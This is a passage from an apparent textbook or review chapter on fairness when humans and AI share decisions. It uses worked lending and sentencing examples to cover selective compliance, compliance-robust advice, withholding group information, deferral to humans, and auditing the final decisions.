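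The last row of the table looks like a better compromise. It leaves a gap of ten points, but the lender makes only 1 less than under the best parity rule, and 40 more people get loans. It is less clear whether the 15 people at 0.6 should want those loans. With the values Hertweck and colleagues propose, each is 4.6 better off than if refused, but in the credit-score model from *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, each can expect their score to fall by 15 points.

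### Fairness between decision makers

Decision makers can also differ from one another. *Fair Decision Utility in Human-AI Collaboration* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies whether an AI serves different groups of decision makers equally well. Suppose a bank has experienced and new loan officers. When an officer has high confidence and the AI reports a confidence of 0.75, applicants repay at a rate of 0.85 if the officer is experienced and 0.7 if the officer is new. If both officers lend in these cases, the experienced one makes 0.4 per loan and the new one loses 0.2.

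Gao and colleagues prove that neither calibration nor human alignment is enough to remove such differences. They add a condition called *inter-group alignment*, under which the same pair of human and AI confidence values means the same probability for every group of decision makers. To achieve it, they calibrate the AI within each combination of decision-maker group and level of confidence. In tests on four tasks, this made utility more equal between the groups without lowering it overall.

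The method resembles calibration by applicant group, but it aims for fairness to officers rather than applicants. A bank could give every officer equally useful advice and still accept 80% of applicants in A and 55% in B. Unequal advice to officers can also lead to unequal treatment of applicants when the two aren't matched at random. If new officers handle most applications from B, perhaps because the bank sends them to its poorer branches, advice that works less well for new officers leads to more mistakes about people in B. Good applicants in B will be refused more often even if every officer applies the same threshold.

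## Designing advice for a human who may not follow it

The fair rules described so far all assume that someone applies them in every case. But a loan officer who makes the final decision can follow the AI's advice for some applicants and overrule it for others, which researchers call *selective compliance*. If she overrules it more often for one group, advice that treats the groups equally can make her decisions less equal than they were without it.

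Suppose that, without AI advice, the officer accepts 70% of the applicants in group A who would repay and 40% of those in group B. The bank introduces an AI that recommends accepting 80% of such applicants in each group, so its advice satisfies equal opportunity. The officer follows the AI for group A but her own judgement for group B. She now accepts 80% and 40%, and the gap has grown from 30 points to 40. If the AI had recommended accepting 55% in each group, she could not have widened the gap by following it for only one group.

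| Officer follows the advice for | Gap if the advice is 80% for both | Gap if the advice is 55% for both |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30 | 30 |
| Group A only | 40 | 15 |
| Group B only | 10, with B ahead | 15 |
| Both groups | 0 | 0 |

On their own, the two sets of advice are equally fair. But 55% lies between the officer's own rates for the two groups, so moving either group towards it brings the groups closer together. Since 80% is above both rates, moving the higher group towards it widens the gap.

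When the officer follows the 80% advice only for A, the gap widens, but the result is not necessarily worse. More good applicants in A get loans, and nobody in B loses one unless the bank can make only a limited number of loans. When she follows the 55% advice only for A, the gap halves because she refuses more good applicants in A, which is levelling down. The bank can avoid both the wider gap and the levelling down by recommending 70% for each group. That advice matches the officer's own rate for A, so it can change her decisions only by helping people in B.

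### Advice that cannot widen the gap

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023), in *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, call advice *compliance-robustly fair* if it cannot make the gap wider than it would be under the human's decisions alone, no matter when she follows it. They assume that the designer knows how the human decides without advice but not when she will follow it. They sort people into types by all their features, such as education and past defaults, except their group. For each type x in each group, the human has some probability of accepting a person, and the AI recommends a probability.

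Let A be the group with the higher acceptance rate under the human's own policy. The theorem is that advice is robust if and only if

advice(x, A) ≤ human(x, A) for every type x

advice(x, B) ≥ human(x, B) for every type x

gap under the advice ≤ gap under the human's own policy

The conditions on individual types ensure that following the advice can only lower A's acceptance rate or raise B's, so A's lead can't grow. B might overtake A, but B's lead is largest when the human follows all the advice, and the condition on the overall gap limits the lead in that case.

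The conditions must hold for every type, because if the advice breaks them for even one, an officer who follows only that part can widen the gap. Suppose the AI recommends accepting more homeowners and fewer renters in A, with no change in A's overall rate. An officer who follows only the advice about A's homeowners will widen the gap.

The theorem also covers an officer who follows advice at random, follows it only when it is close to her own view, or averages it with her own view. It doesn't cover one who reacts against the advice. If the AI recommends accepting 45% of some type in B and she drops from 40% to 30% because she resents the interference, the gap can widen. Ge and colleagues state the theorem for equal opportunity and show that fair advice can backfire in the same way under demographic parity and equalized odds.

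Robustness is most restrictive when the human is already fair. If she accepts the same share of good applicants in both groups, any change she adopts in only one group opens a gap, so the only robust advice is advice that repeats her own decisions. A bank with such an officer has to accept some risk to fairness if it wants the AI to improve on her decisions.

A designer who knows more about the officer can relax the conditions. For example, an officer who doesn't know which group an applicant belongs to can't deliberately follow advice only for members of A. But she might come close by following it only in neighbourhoods where most people belong to A.

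### What the guarantee costs

The best robust advice is the most accurate advice that meets the three conditions, and a computer can find it by ordinary optimisation. Usually, the AI gives its best prediction for a type when correcting the human's decisions about that type would narrow the gap, and repeats what the human would have done when correcting them would widen it. Ge and colleagues prove that such advice can improve on the human whenever her decisions have a gap and she is too generous to at least one type in A or too strict with at least one type in B.

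The AI has to leave the officer's other mistakes alone. Suppose she is deciding on the 200 applicants. In A, she lends to only 30 of the 40 people at 0.9 and to all 30 at 0.85. In B, she lends to all 20 at 0.9 and to 19 of the 20 at 0.85. She refuses everyone else. The lender makes 49.6, and she accepts 65% of the people who would repay in A and 48% of those in B.

| Advice | Lender's total if she follows all of it | Gap if she follows all of it | Widest gap if she follows some of it |
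|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6 | 17 | 17 |
| Highest average utility | 56 | 27 | 28 |
| Equal opportunity | 50.5 | 0 | 28 |
| Best robust advice | 50 | 16 | 17 |
| Robust and equal opportunity | 46.8 | 0 | 17 |

The robust AI can point out the one good applicant she missed in B, which is worth 0.4. It can't mention the ten excellent applicants she missed in A, which would be worth 6, because she might follow only that advice. A bank that adopts robust advice therefore knowingly withholds a correction that would help those ten people and hurt nobody in B.

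In the last row, the AI has to leave A's rate at 65% and bring B up to it, which means recommending loans to about 16 people at 0.7. The lender would make more profit without the AI. With this officer, advice can have any two of these three properties, but not all of them: being fair on its own, being robust, and being more profitable than her own decisions.

Ge and colleagues prove that such conflicts exist with a simpler example, in which everyone within a group looks alike. Suppose 90% of one group and 10% of the other have the good outcome, and the human's estimates are 90% and 5%. An AI can safely correct the 5% to 10%. But to satisfy equal opportunity, it must give both groups the same estimate. The best shared estimate is 50%, which has an average squared error of 0.25, compared with about 0.09 for the human's estimates.

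That proof does not depend on robustness. Equal advice would be less accurate than this human even if she followed every recommendation, so the example shows only that fairness and accuracy conflict when the groups differ enormously. The conflict disappears if the most accurate policy is already fair. Ge and colleagues prove that advice can then have all three properties, as long as the human has a gap and makes a correctable mistake.

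"Fair Decisions with AI Assistance" concludes that a designer may do better to give up fairness in the advice itself. This would be awkward for a bank whose auditors examine only the AI. The best robust advice in the table has a gap of 16 points and would look worse to them than the equal opportunity advice, even though the equal opportunity advice could leave the bank's decisions with a gap of 28 points.

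### A simulation of Virginia's judges

In July 2002, Virginia began giving judges a risk assessment to help identify people convicted of non-violent felonies who could safely avoid prison. Racial disparities then grew in the courts where the tool seemed to have the most influence. Ge and colleagues used 22,433 sentencing decisions from 2000 to 2004 to simulate the effects of other kinds of advice.

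The researchers first estimated each judge's own policy from the 15,106 decisions made before the tool arrived. If a judge gave someone a sentence well below the state guidelines, such as six months or less when the guidelines called for more than a year, they inferred that the judge thought the person unlikely to reoffend. They used the later decisions to estimate the kinds of cases in which each judge followed the tool. They then replaced the tool's advice with other advice and assumed that each judge would follow it in the same kinds of cases. They defined fairness as equal opportunity for black and white defendants who would not reoffend within three years of release.

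| Advice | Share of the 170 judges whose decisions became less fair |
|---|---|
| Most accurate | 54% |
| Most accurate that satisfies equal opportunity | 14% |
| Most accurate that is robust | 2 judges, by a negligible amount |

The conventionally fair advice improved both fairness and accuracy on average, but 27% of judges became less accurate with it. Virginia's actual tool did worse than all three and made nearly every judge less accurate and less fair. Ge and colleagues attribute the two exceptions under robust advice to estimation error.

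They also looked at 21 judges whose decisions became less fair under every kind of advice except the robust kind. Advice more lenient than the judge's own view increased compliance more for white defendants than for black ones. The same pattern appears in the 80% example, where the officer accepts favourable advice about one group only.

The comparison of the three kinds of advice assumes that judges would have followed different advice in the same kinds of cases, which may not be true. The theorem doesn't need this assumption because it allows any pattern of compliance, but it does depend on knowing the judge's own policy. If the estimate of that policy is wrong by up to ε for each type of defendant, the final gap can exceed the judge's original gap by up to 4ε. With errors of up to five percentage points, the theorem therefore can't rule out an increase of up to 20 points.

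The judge's own policy may also change. People's confidence can shift to match that of an AI they work with, as the experiment on aligned confidence found. A court could re-estimate the policy only from decisions made without advice, and there will be no new decisions of that kind once every judge has the tool.

Robust advice also depends on the judge and the defendant's race. A severe judge and a lenient one could receive different advice about the same defendant, partly confirming each judge's habits. Using race this way raises the same legal problem as group-specific thresholds. The AI could never recommend more leniency towards a white defendant than the judge would have shown anyway, so some white defendants would go to prison even though the AI had identified them as low-risk. With loans, a bank might defend withholding such advice by citing a limited budget, but that defence is weaker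 here because sparing one low-risk defendant doesn't require imprisoning another.

### Hiding the group from the AI

Robust advice uses group membership, but many organisations remove it from the AI's data so that two people who are otherwise alike get the same score. This ensures equal treatment if the AI makes the decision. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows that removing group membership can make treatment less equal if a person makes the decision and starts with mistaken beliefs about the groups.

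In their model, the decision maker has prior beliefs about the average outcome in each group, among people who are otherwise alike. The AI then shows her an average from past cases, either for both groups together or for the applicant's group alone. She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, giving the data more weight when there is more of it.

In the simplest version, the groups are equal in size and her uncertainty about one group is independent of her uncertainty about the other. A combined average then tells her nothing about the difference between the groups, so she goes on believing in the same difference as before. After seeing separate averages, the difference she believes in is, on average,

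(σ² × prior difference + m × τ² × true difference) ÷ (σ² + m × τ²)

where m is the number of past cases in each group, σ² is the variance of individual outcomes and τ² is the variance of her prior belief about each group. As m grows, the true difference counts for more.

Suppose applicants with a certain kind of file repay at a rate of 0.82 in A and 0.78 in B, but the officer believes the rates are 0.9 and 0.7. The variance of individual outcomes is about 0.16, and we take τ to be 0.1.

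| What the AI reports | Officer's estimate for A | Officer's estimate for B | Her decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average for both groups | 0.9 | 0.7 | Accept A, refuse B |
| Separate averages, 16 past cases per group | 0.86 | 0.74 | Accept A, refuse B |
| Separate averages, 144 past cases per group | 0.83 | 0.77 | Accept both |

The AI that ignores group membership gives everyone a score of 0.8, yet the officer's decisions are as unequal as they could be. When the AI uses group membership, its scores differ slightly between the groups but, with enough data, lead her to treat them alike. The lender also gains, since each loan to someone in B at 0.78 earns 0.12.

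Gillis and colleagues prove more generally that if the decision maker overestimates a difference between the groups, separate averages based on enough data will produce a smaller difference in her decisions than a combined average does, as long as evidence can change her beliefs. When there is a real difference between the groups, an automated system that uses group membership becomes more accurate but treats people less equally, whereas using group membership to advise a biased human makes decisions both more accurate and more equal.

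The result applies to people who exaggerate a difference between groups. By the same formula, someone who underestimates a real difference will treat the groups less equally after seeing separate averages. The result also assumes that the officer wants to be accurate. If she refuses people in B because she dislikes them, better information won't change her mind. And if past discrimination has distorted the records, the separate averages she sees will be distorted too. Gillis and colleagues leave biased preferences and biased data to future work, so a bank would need to know why its officers treat the groups differently before deciding what to show them.

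### The mathematics test

Gillis and colleagues tested the idea with 1,241 people recruited online, who made 14,248 guesses about how well other people had done on a six-question mathematics test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, along with the average score of a group of other test-takers. Some participants saw an average that combined men and women, while others saw one for the test-taker's gender only. The average also covered either all ages and levels of education, only people similar in age, or only people similar in both age and education. Participants earned more for accurate guesses.

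Women had done better than men on the test. Participants who saw combined averages guessed, on the whole, that men had done better. Those who saw separate averages for each gender rated men and women about equally, so the separate averages reduced the disparity, as the model predicts.

These figures weight the profiles to match the test-takers as a whole, among whom fewer women than men had degrees. When the men and women instead have the same mix of ages and education, participants who saw combined averages rated the sexes about equally, and gender-specific averages led them to rate women higher. The gender-specific averages brought their guesses closer to the truth but widened the gap between their ratings of men and women.

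This second comparison is closer to the theory, which concerns people who differ only in their group. The comparison suggests participants weren't biased against women with a given profile. Gillis and colleagues think participants misunderstood how education relates to performance for men and for women, and so underrated women as a group because fewer of them had degrees. The experiment is good evidence that group-specific information can correct mistaken beliefs, but it only partly supports the model's explanation. The results are preliminary, and the participants were guessing test scores with nothing at stake for the people they judged.

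### Withholding information from an accurate decision maker

Gillis and colleagues' decision maker is honest but misinformed, while Liang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm Design*, consider one whose beliefs are correct but who cares only about accuracy. A regulator who also cares about the gap between groups can't dictate the decisions but can control the information the decision maker receives, for example by banning an input, adding noise to it or making it less precise. In 1997, administrators at the University of California, Berkeley, did something similar by grouping applicants' admission test scores into intervals before passing them to the law school's admissions committee.

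Liang and colleagues give an example in which withholding everything is best for some regulators. Half the people in each of two groups are qualified. A test identifies them perfectly in the first group but is right only 60% of the time in the second.

| What the decision maker sees | Wrong decisions, first group | Wrong decisions, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| The test result | 0% | 40% |
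| The test result, with noise added for the first group | 40% | 40% |

A regulator who cares only about equality, and can't treat the groups differently, should ban the test. Even a vague version of the result would be more informative about the first group and so create a gap between the groups. But the ban achieves equality by leaving both groups with more wrong decisions than they would get with the test. A regulator who wants to help the worse-off group would allow the test.

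A regulator who can use group membership could instead make the first group's results wrong 40% of the time, which would give both groups the same error rate without harming the second. This does less damage than the ban, but it is still levelling down, and people in the first group could fairly ask why the regulator had spoiled accurate results.

In the version published in 2026, Liang and colleagues state that a regulator is justified in reducing accuracy for both groups to narrow the gap between them if and only if the inputs have a property they call *group skew*. Inputs are skewed if one group has fewer errors than the other even under the rule that is best for the other group. This might happen if hospitals keep better records on rich patients than on poor ones. "Justified" here means that at least one reasonable way of weighing fairness against accuracy, but not necessarily every one,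 would support the reduction.

If the inputs aren't skewed, a regulator who wants fewer errors and a smaller gap makes a mistake by banning the use of group membership. However the regulator weighs the two goals, some way of using group membership does better than anything possible without it.

A related result is that a university administration never gains by completely banning another input, such as test scores, if it can use applicants' race and the input would change the best decision about someone in the worse-off group. It could instead release scores selectively, for instance only for outstanding applicants from that group. If it can't use race, as in the US since the Supreme Court ruled against Harvard, an administration that cares enough about equality may prefer to ban the scores. A ban on using race, though meant to make admissions neutral, can therefore give universities a reason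 to discard useful information.

Liang and colleagues prove that a regulator who controls the decision maker's information can bring about any feasible pair of error rates that leaves the decision maker at least as well off as they would be with no information. The regulator reduces everything the AI knows to a recommendation, which the decision maker follows because it is better than guessing.

The same reasoning applies to the lender. With no information about individuals, it would lend to all 200 applicants and make 6. A regulator can therefore induce any policy that earns more than this, including demographic parity, which earns 50. The AI could report 0.8 for all 70 people in B whose probability of repaying is 0.7 or above, and the true probabilities for everyone else. This score is calibrated because 56 of the 70 are expected to repay. A lender who applies the ordinary threshold of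 0.75 would accept 70 people from each group even if it didn't care about fairness, and couldn't tell which 30 loans were losing it money.

The biased official in the bail example used the same method when he ignored the differences between white defendants to release them all. A regulator may have a better motive, but the method can still harm the group it is meant to help. The 20 people in B at 0.9 now look no better than those at 0.7, so a lender that sets interest rates by risk would charge them more. The method also fails if the loan officer has information of her own that lets her pick out the people at 0.7, because she will refuse them and the gap in acceptance rates will return.

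### Warning people that the AI is biased

The opposite approach is to tell the decision maker more, including how the AI treats different groups. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested a chart showing how biased an AI's recommendations were between ethnic groups and how much each piece of information contributed to the bias.

The researchers asked 48 Americans without legal expertise to grant or deny parole to people whose profiles came from the COMPAS data, altered so that race and sex were unrelated to reoffending. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI's recommendations and 32 with both recommendations and the chart, in varying order. The recommendations did not come from a real AI. They were right exactly half the time, and the bias in each chart was random.

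Participants' accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout, but the gaps between groups shrank.

| | Alone | With AI | With AI and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Average gap in accuracy, by race | 27 points | 17 points | 11 points |
| Average gap in accuracy, by sex | 24 points | 17 points | 11 points |
| Average gap expected from an unbiased participant by chance | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

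Daish and colleagues conclude that the chart made decisions fairer, but luck is a simpler explanation of their results. They measured the size of each participant's gap regardless of which group it favoured, so random mistakes don't cancel out. Someone who decides about only four black and four white candidates will often be more accurate about one group just by luck. With 16 of each, luck matters much less. The last row, which is a calculation and not one of their results, shows that an unbiased participant who was right 60% of the time would have produced nearly the same pattern.

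Daish and colleagues report that they simulated the effect of the unequal numbers of decisions beforehand and found that it was not significant. That is hard to accept given the size of the effect. A fair test would give every condition the same number of decisions, or compare signed gaps so that chance differences average out across participants.

The share of parole refusals that were correct also rose, from 45% to 53% with the AI and 63% with the chart. The 45% is odd because half the candidates went on to reoffend, so if 60% of all decisions were right, more than half of all refusals must have been right. The small number of decisions is probably the cause here too, because some participants refused few or none of their eight candidates, which would lower the average.

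Participants rated the system less easy to use with the chart (65 out of 100) than with the AI alone (73). When asked about the charts, they correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. They agreed with the AI's recommendations about as often as before, in 57% of cases compared with 59%, so there is little sign that the warnings changed how much they relied on it.

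## Deciding which cases the AI and which the human should settle

A bank can avoid the problem of half-followed advice by letting the AI settle some applications alone and giving the rest to a loan officer. Researchers call passing a case to the human *deferral*. The fairness condition still applies to all the decisions together, and they may not meet it even if the AI and the officer are each fair on their own.

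### The better decider for each case

Without a fairness condition, the lender should defer a case when

human's expected utility − cost of the human's time > AI's expected utility

As with the threshold rule, the lender can consider each case separately. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) states the same rule in terms of losses and traces it to Chow's 1970 work.

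Suppose again that the officer's only extra knowledge is which of the people at 0.7 repay at a rate of 0.8 and which at 0.6. Her time costs the lender 0.04 per review. The AI refuses everyone at 0.7, so the lender earns nothing from them. The officer lends to the half who repay at 0.8, which earns 0.1 per application on average, or 0.06 after the cost of her time. The lender therefore sends her the 50 people at 0.7, and its total rises from 56 to 59.

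Whether the AI should leave a case to the human depends on whether the human would do better, not on how unsure the AI is. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) made this point in *Predict Responsibly*, which introduced *learning to defer*. An older method, rejection learning, gave a model a fixed penalty for each case it passed on, as if the human were equally good at all of them. Learning to defer replaces that penalty with the human's actual losses. In the paper's example, a model is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment, but the doctor is even worse. Rejection learning would pass these cases to the doctor, while learning to defer would leave them with the model.

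### A price on acceptances by either decider

In *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, Charusaie and Samadi (2024) work out how a fairness condition changes this rule. They maximise accuracy, but the same reasoning applies to the lender's utilities.

Under demographic parity, each acceptance carries a price s, which is positive in group A and negative in group B. This is the Lagrange multiplier that produced group-specific thresholds, divided by the size of the group. The lender now has three options for each applicant:

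refuse: 0

accept: 4p − 3 − s

send to the officer: h − t − s × a

Here h is the expected utility of the officer's decision, t is the cost of her time and a is the probability that she accepts. The lender picks the option with the highest value. When the AI decides, its threshold is 0.75 + s/4. The deferral rule also changes, because the lender has to consider how likely the officer is to accept as well as how good her decisions are. Under equal opportunity, an acceptance counts only if the applicant would repay, so a becomes the probability that the officer accepts *and* the applicant repays, and the term for acceptance by the AI becomes s × p.

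In the example, the right price is 0.4 in A and −0.4 in B. For someone at 0.7 in B, acceptance by the AI is worth 0.2 and a review by the officer is worth 0.26, so the lender sends them to the officer. For someone at 0.7 in A, a review is worth −0.14, so the AI refuses them without one.

The bank might prefer to make the AI fair first and decide later which cases to defer. An AI that satisfies demographic parity on its own accepts 70 people in each group, including the 30 at 0.7 in B. If the bank then applies the ordinary deferral rule, the officer decides every case at 0.7. She accepts 10 more people in A than the AI did and 15 fewer in B.

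| Method | Sent to officer, A and B | Accepted in A | Accepted in B | Lender's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness condition | 20 and 30 | 80 | 55 | 59 |
| Fair AI, then ordinary deferral | 20 and 30 | 80 | 55 | 59 |
| Fair AI, then fair deferral | 0 and 0 | 70 | 70 | 50 |
| AI and deferral chosen together | 0 and 30 | 55 | 55 | 51.8 |

Making the AI fair beforehand had no effect on the final decisions. Requiring parity in the second stage doesn't fix the method, because every useful deferral either raises A's acceptance rate or lowers B's, so the bank can't use the officer without opening a gap. Choosing both rules together brings in 1.8 more. This gain again comes from levelling down, since the AI can then be stricter in A to match what the officer does in B.

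Charusaie and Samadi also allow for a limit on how many cases the human can take. Finding the best rule that doesn't use chance is then NP-hard, since it amounts to choosing the most valuable set of cases that fits within the limit. Allowing lotteries among tied cases turns the problem into an ordinary linear programme.

### Two fair deciders, one unfair result

An example from Charusaie and Samadi shows why a system can be unfair even when its parts are fair. In this version, four people apply for loans, and all of them would repay.

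| Applicant | AI alone | Officer alone | Best division of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First in A | accept | refuse | AI accepts |
| Second in A | refuse | accept | officer accepts |
| First in B | accept | accept | either accepts |
| Second in B | refuse | refuse | either refuses |

The AI and the officer each accept half of each group, so each satisfies demographic parity. Each also satisfies equal opportunity, the condition that Charusaie and Samadi use. But when the bank gives each case to whoever would get it right, it accepts both people in A and only one in B. The AI and the officer make different mistakes about A, so each is right where the other is wrong, but they make the same mistake about B.

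No way of dividing the cases between these two deciders is both fair and right in more than half the cases. The bank could restore parity only by refusing someone in A who would repay, which helps nobody in B. A second officer who judges people in B differently would be a better remedy.

### What the experiments found

Madras and colleagues tested learning to defer on the COMPAS data and a set of health records, with a penalty for unequal error rates in the final decisions. They simulated the humans with other trained models that had extra information. When the simulated human was strongly biased, the system learned to defer at different rates for the two groups to counteract the bias. When the simulated human was unreliable about some people, such as younger defendants, the system deferred fewer of those cases. The best combinations of model and human were more accurate than either alone,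 even though this simulated human was less accurate overall than the model.

Later work extended the idea to several humans. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, trained a system to detect offensive posts with the help of 20 simulated experts, 15 of them less accurate on posts in African-American English. The model alone was right 89% of the time. Adding the experts raised this to 92%, and training the system to minimise its error rate on the dialect it served worse raised it to 98%, with almost no difference between dialects. Both fairness and accuracy improved because the system could find an expert who was good at each kind of post.

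Charusaie and Samadi used real human predictions for 1,000 COMPAS cases, made by people who had read a short description of each defendant. Their method achieved smaller racial gaps in the final decisions than two earlier methods, though it wasn't necessarily more accurate when a gap of any size was allowed.

Deferring whatever the AI is unsure about has worked less well. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) let models withhold their least confident predictions on five datasets. Average accuracy rose on all of them, but the worst-served group usually gained less than the others. When models judged whether one sentence follows from another, withholding half the predictions raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. In a task about hair colour, accuracy in the worst group fell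 because the model was most confident about that group when it was wrong. Models first trained to be about equally accurate in every group largely avoided the problem. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark, likewise found that withholding uncertain predictions reduced errors without balancing outcomes between groups.

Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, also withhold predictions that seem unfair, which narrows the gaps among the cases the AI decides. But applicants whose cases go to a human still get a decision, so a bank that leaves those decisions out of its figures could look fair just by referring its awkward cases to humans.

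All these methods treat the human's accuracy as fixed, but it may depend on the mix of cases the human receives. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that deferral can give people a very lopsided set of cases. In a collection of chest X-rays where only 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung, systems that deferred a tenth of all cases deferred between 38% and 48% of those with the condition. The researchers then asked 226 people to classify 150 deferred images of galaxies as smooth or not. Participants who saw mostly one type made more mistakes about that type than participants who saw a balanced set. Pesenti and colleagues tentatively suggest that people expect a mixture and start to doubt a long run of identical answers, as students do in a multiple-choice test.

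If that happens with loans, h and a depend on which cases the officer receives, and the bank has to measure both again whenever it changes the deferral rule. The fair rule in the example would send her only people from group B, which could change how she judges them.

### Matching cases with officers

Most banks and courts have more than one human decision maker, some stricter than others. *Enhancing the Accuracy and Fairness of Human Decision Making* (Valera, Singla and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2018) proposes using these differences to assign cases. It assumes that every judge estimates risk equally well but applies a personal threshold, which may differ by the defendant's race. A computer assigns each case to a judge whose threshold gives the desired result, instead of assigning cases at random.

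Suppose the bank has a strict officer who lends only at 0.88 or above and a lenient one who lends at 0.65 or above. If the strict officer handled all 200 applicants, the bank would make only 36, and if the lenient one did, it would make 46. Random assignment makes 41 on average. If the bank sends everyone at 0.85 to the lenient officer and everyone at 0.7 to the strict one, it makes the full 56 without either officer changing her threshold. If it also sends the 30 people at 0.7 in B to the lenient officer, it achieves demographic parity and makes 50. In both arrangements, each officer can handle exactly 100 cases.

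With many judges, assigning cases is a *matching* problem. Each possible pair of judge and case has an expected utility, and the computer looks for the set of pairs with the highest total. Fairness constraints limit the number of favourable decisions in each group. If the judges' thresholds are unknown, each decision narrows the range in which a judge's threshold can lie. The computer picks a plausible value from that range at random, so it sometimes tries judges it knows little about. If it always used its best single guess, it might never discover that another judge is a better choice.

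Valera and colleagues tested this on the COMPAS data with simulated judges, assigning 20 cases at a time. Their assignments produced higher utility and a smaller racial gap than random ones. The assignments could meet the fairness limits more often when the judges varied more, and could still meet them when half the judges were biased against one race. Assuming that the judges are equally skilled is a strong assumption, since a real officer may be strict about a group because she can't tell its good risks from its bad ones.

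More seriously, whoever assigns the cases now makes the decisions. The bank knows what each officer will do and sends the 20 people at 0.7 in A to the strict officer because she will refuse them. Random assignment at least prevents anyone from picking a judge to get a particular result.

### Unequal routes to a decision

Deferral is open to a similar complaint even when nobody has chosen the outcome in advance. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) argue that withholding uncertain predictions creates a "two-track" process. Lenders often have less data on minority applicants, so a rule based on uncertainty sends more of them to manual review, where they wait longer and depend more on which officer they get. Sargeant and colleagues think this could be indirect discrimination under Britain's Equality Act 2010 unless the lender can justify it, and they doubt that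 human review is reliably better. They prefer to show the officer every prediction, with a warning on the uncertain ones. This removes the separate track but brings back the risk that the officer follows the AI for one group and overrules it for the other.

Being sent to a human can help or harm a person, depending on what the AI would have decided. In the lending example, the officer gives people at 0.7 in B an even chance of a loan. That leaves them worse off if the AI would have accepted them and better off if it would have refused them. In the second case, the people with a complaint are those at 0.7 in A, whom the AI refuses without human review.

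A lender can respond by limiting how much deferral rates differ between groups. In *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, Schreuder and Chzhen (2021) derive the most accurate rule for a designer who fixes the deferral rate in each group and requires demographic parity among the cases the AI decides. In each group, the AI defers the cases whose probabilities fall within a band and applies a threshold to the rest. They warn that their method assumes the humans treat the deferred cases accurately and fairly.

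Requiring equal deferral rates adds another adjustment to the lender's rule, which counts against each review in one group and in favour of each review in the other. Without demographic parity, the requirement lowers the total by only 0.4. The lender still sends the officer everyone at 0.7 and adds ten people from A whose decisions she won't change. With demographic parity, it sends her the 30 people at 0.7 in B and an equal number from A whom she is certain to accept, such as those at 0.9. The total falls from 51.8 to 50.6, and 30 people in A wait for a pointless review, which is again levelling down, but in waiting time instead of loans.

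Requiring equal deferral rates among people with the same probability of repaying would address the complaint more directly, because everyone at 0.7 would have the same chance of seeing the officer. The ordinary deferral rule already meets this requirement, since it sends her all 50 people at 0.7. But if the lender also wants demographic parity, its best option is to send her nobody, which gives a total of 50, the same as with the AI alone.

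## Testing whether the joint decisions are fair

A bank's decisions may be unfair even if it carefully chooses a fairness condition, calibrates its AI, designs the advice and divides up the cases, because loan officers don't always behave as the bank expects. An audit has to examine the final decisions, because those are all that applicants receive. In the earlier example, the AI advised accepting 80% of good applicants in each group, so an audit of the AI alone would have approved its advice, even though the gap between the groups grew when the officer followed it only for group A.

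Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on AI in criminal courts and separate three questions: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and what happens to decisions when a judge sees its advice. An answer to one doesn't settle the others, since a tool can predict better than judges but change no decisions if judges ignore it. On the third question, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that these tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

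### Three arrangements to compare

An audit needs the final decisions of the human alone, the human with the AI, and the AI alone. The human's own decisions are the baseline. A gap of 15 points between groups in an officer's assisted decisions is an improvement if her gap was 30 points before she used the AI, but it is worse if her gap was 5. Comparing her assisted decisions with the AI's own shows whether her overrides narrow or widen the gap.

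Comparing decisions before and after the bank introduces the AI is a weak test. If the economy improves in the same year, more applicants in both groups will look creditworthy, and the bank may attribute the resulting change in decisions to the AI. A better test is to show the officer the AI's advice for a random half of the applications. The two halves have similar applicants on average, so a difference in her decisions beyond what chance would produce comes from the advice.

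The officer still makes every decision, so a court or bank can use this design where the law requires a human to decide. Applicants shouldn't learn whether she saw advice, since knowing might change how they behave. She may apply what she learns from the AI to cases where she sees no advice, as people did in the experiment where their confidence moved towards an AI's. The test would then underestimate the influence of the advice. Randomising officers instead of applications avoids this problem but requires many officers.

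### Outcomes that nobody sees

Acceptance rates are easy to audit because every applicant gets a decision, but equal opportunity is harder to audit because the bank never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*.

Random advice solves part of it, as Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) show in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* The share of applicants who would repay is the same in both halves on average. Every additional good borrower the officer accepts with advice is therefore one fewer good applicant refused:

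change in good applicants refused = −(change in good borrowers accepted)

Suppose the advice leads the officer to accept ten more people at 0.7 in each group.

| Per 100 applicants | Loans | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, no advice | 70 | 61.5 | 8.5 |
| Group A, with advice | 80 | 68.5 | 11.5 |
| Group B, no advice | 40 | 35 | 5 |
| Group B, with advice | 50 | 42 | 8 |

In each group, the advice prevents seven wrong refusals and adds three bad loans, so the lender loses 2. The bank can work this out without knowing anything more about the people it refused.

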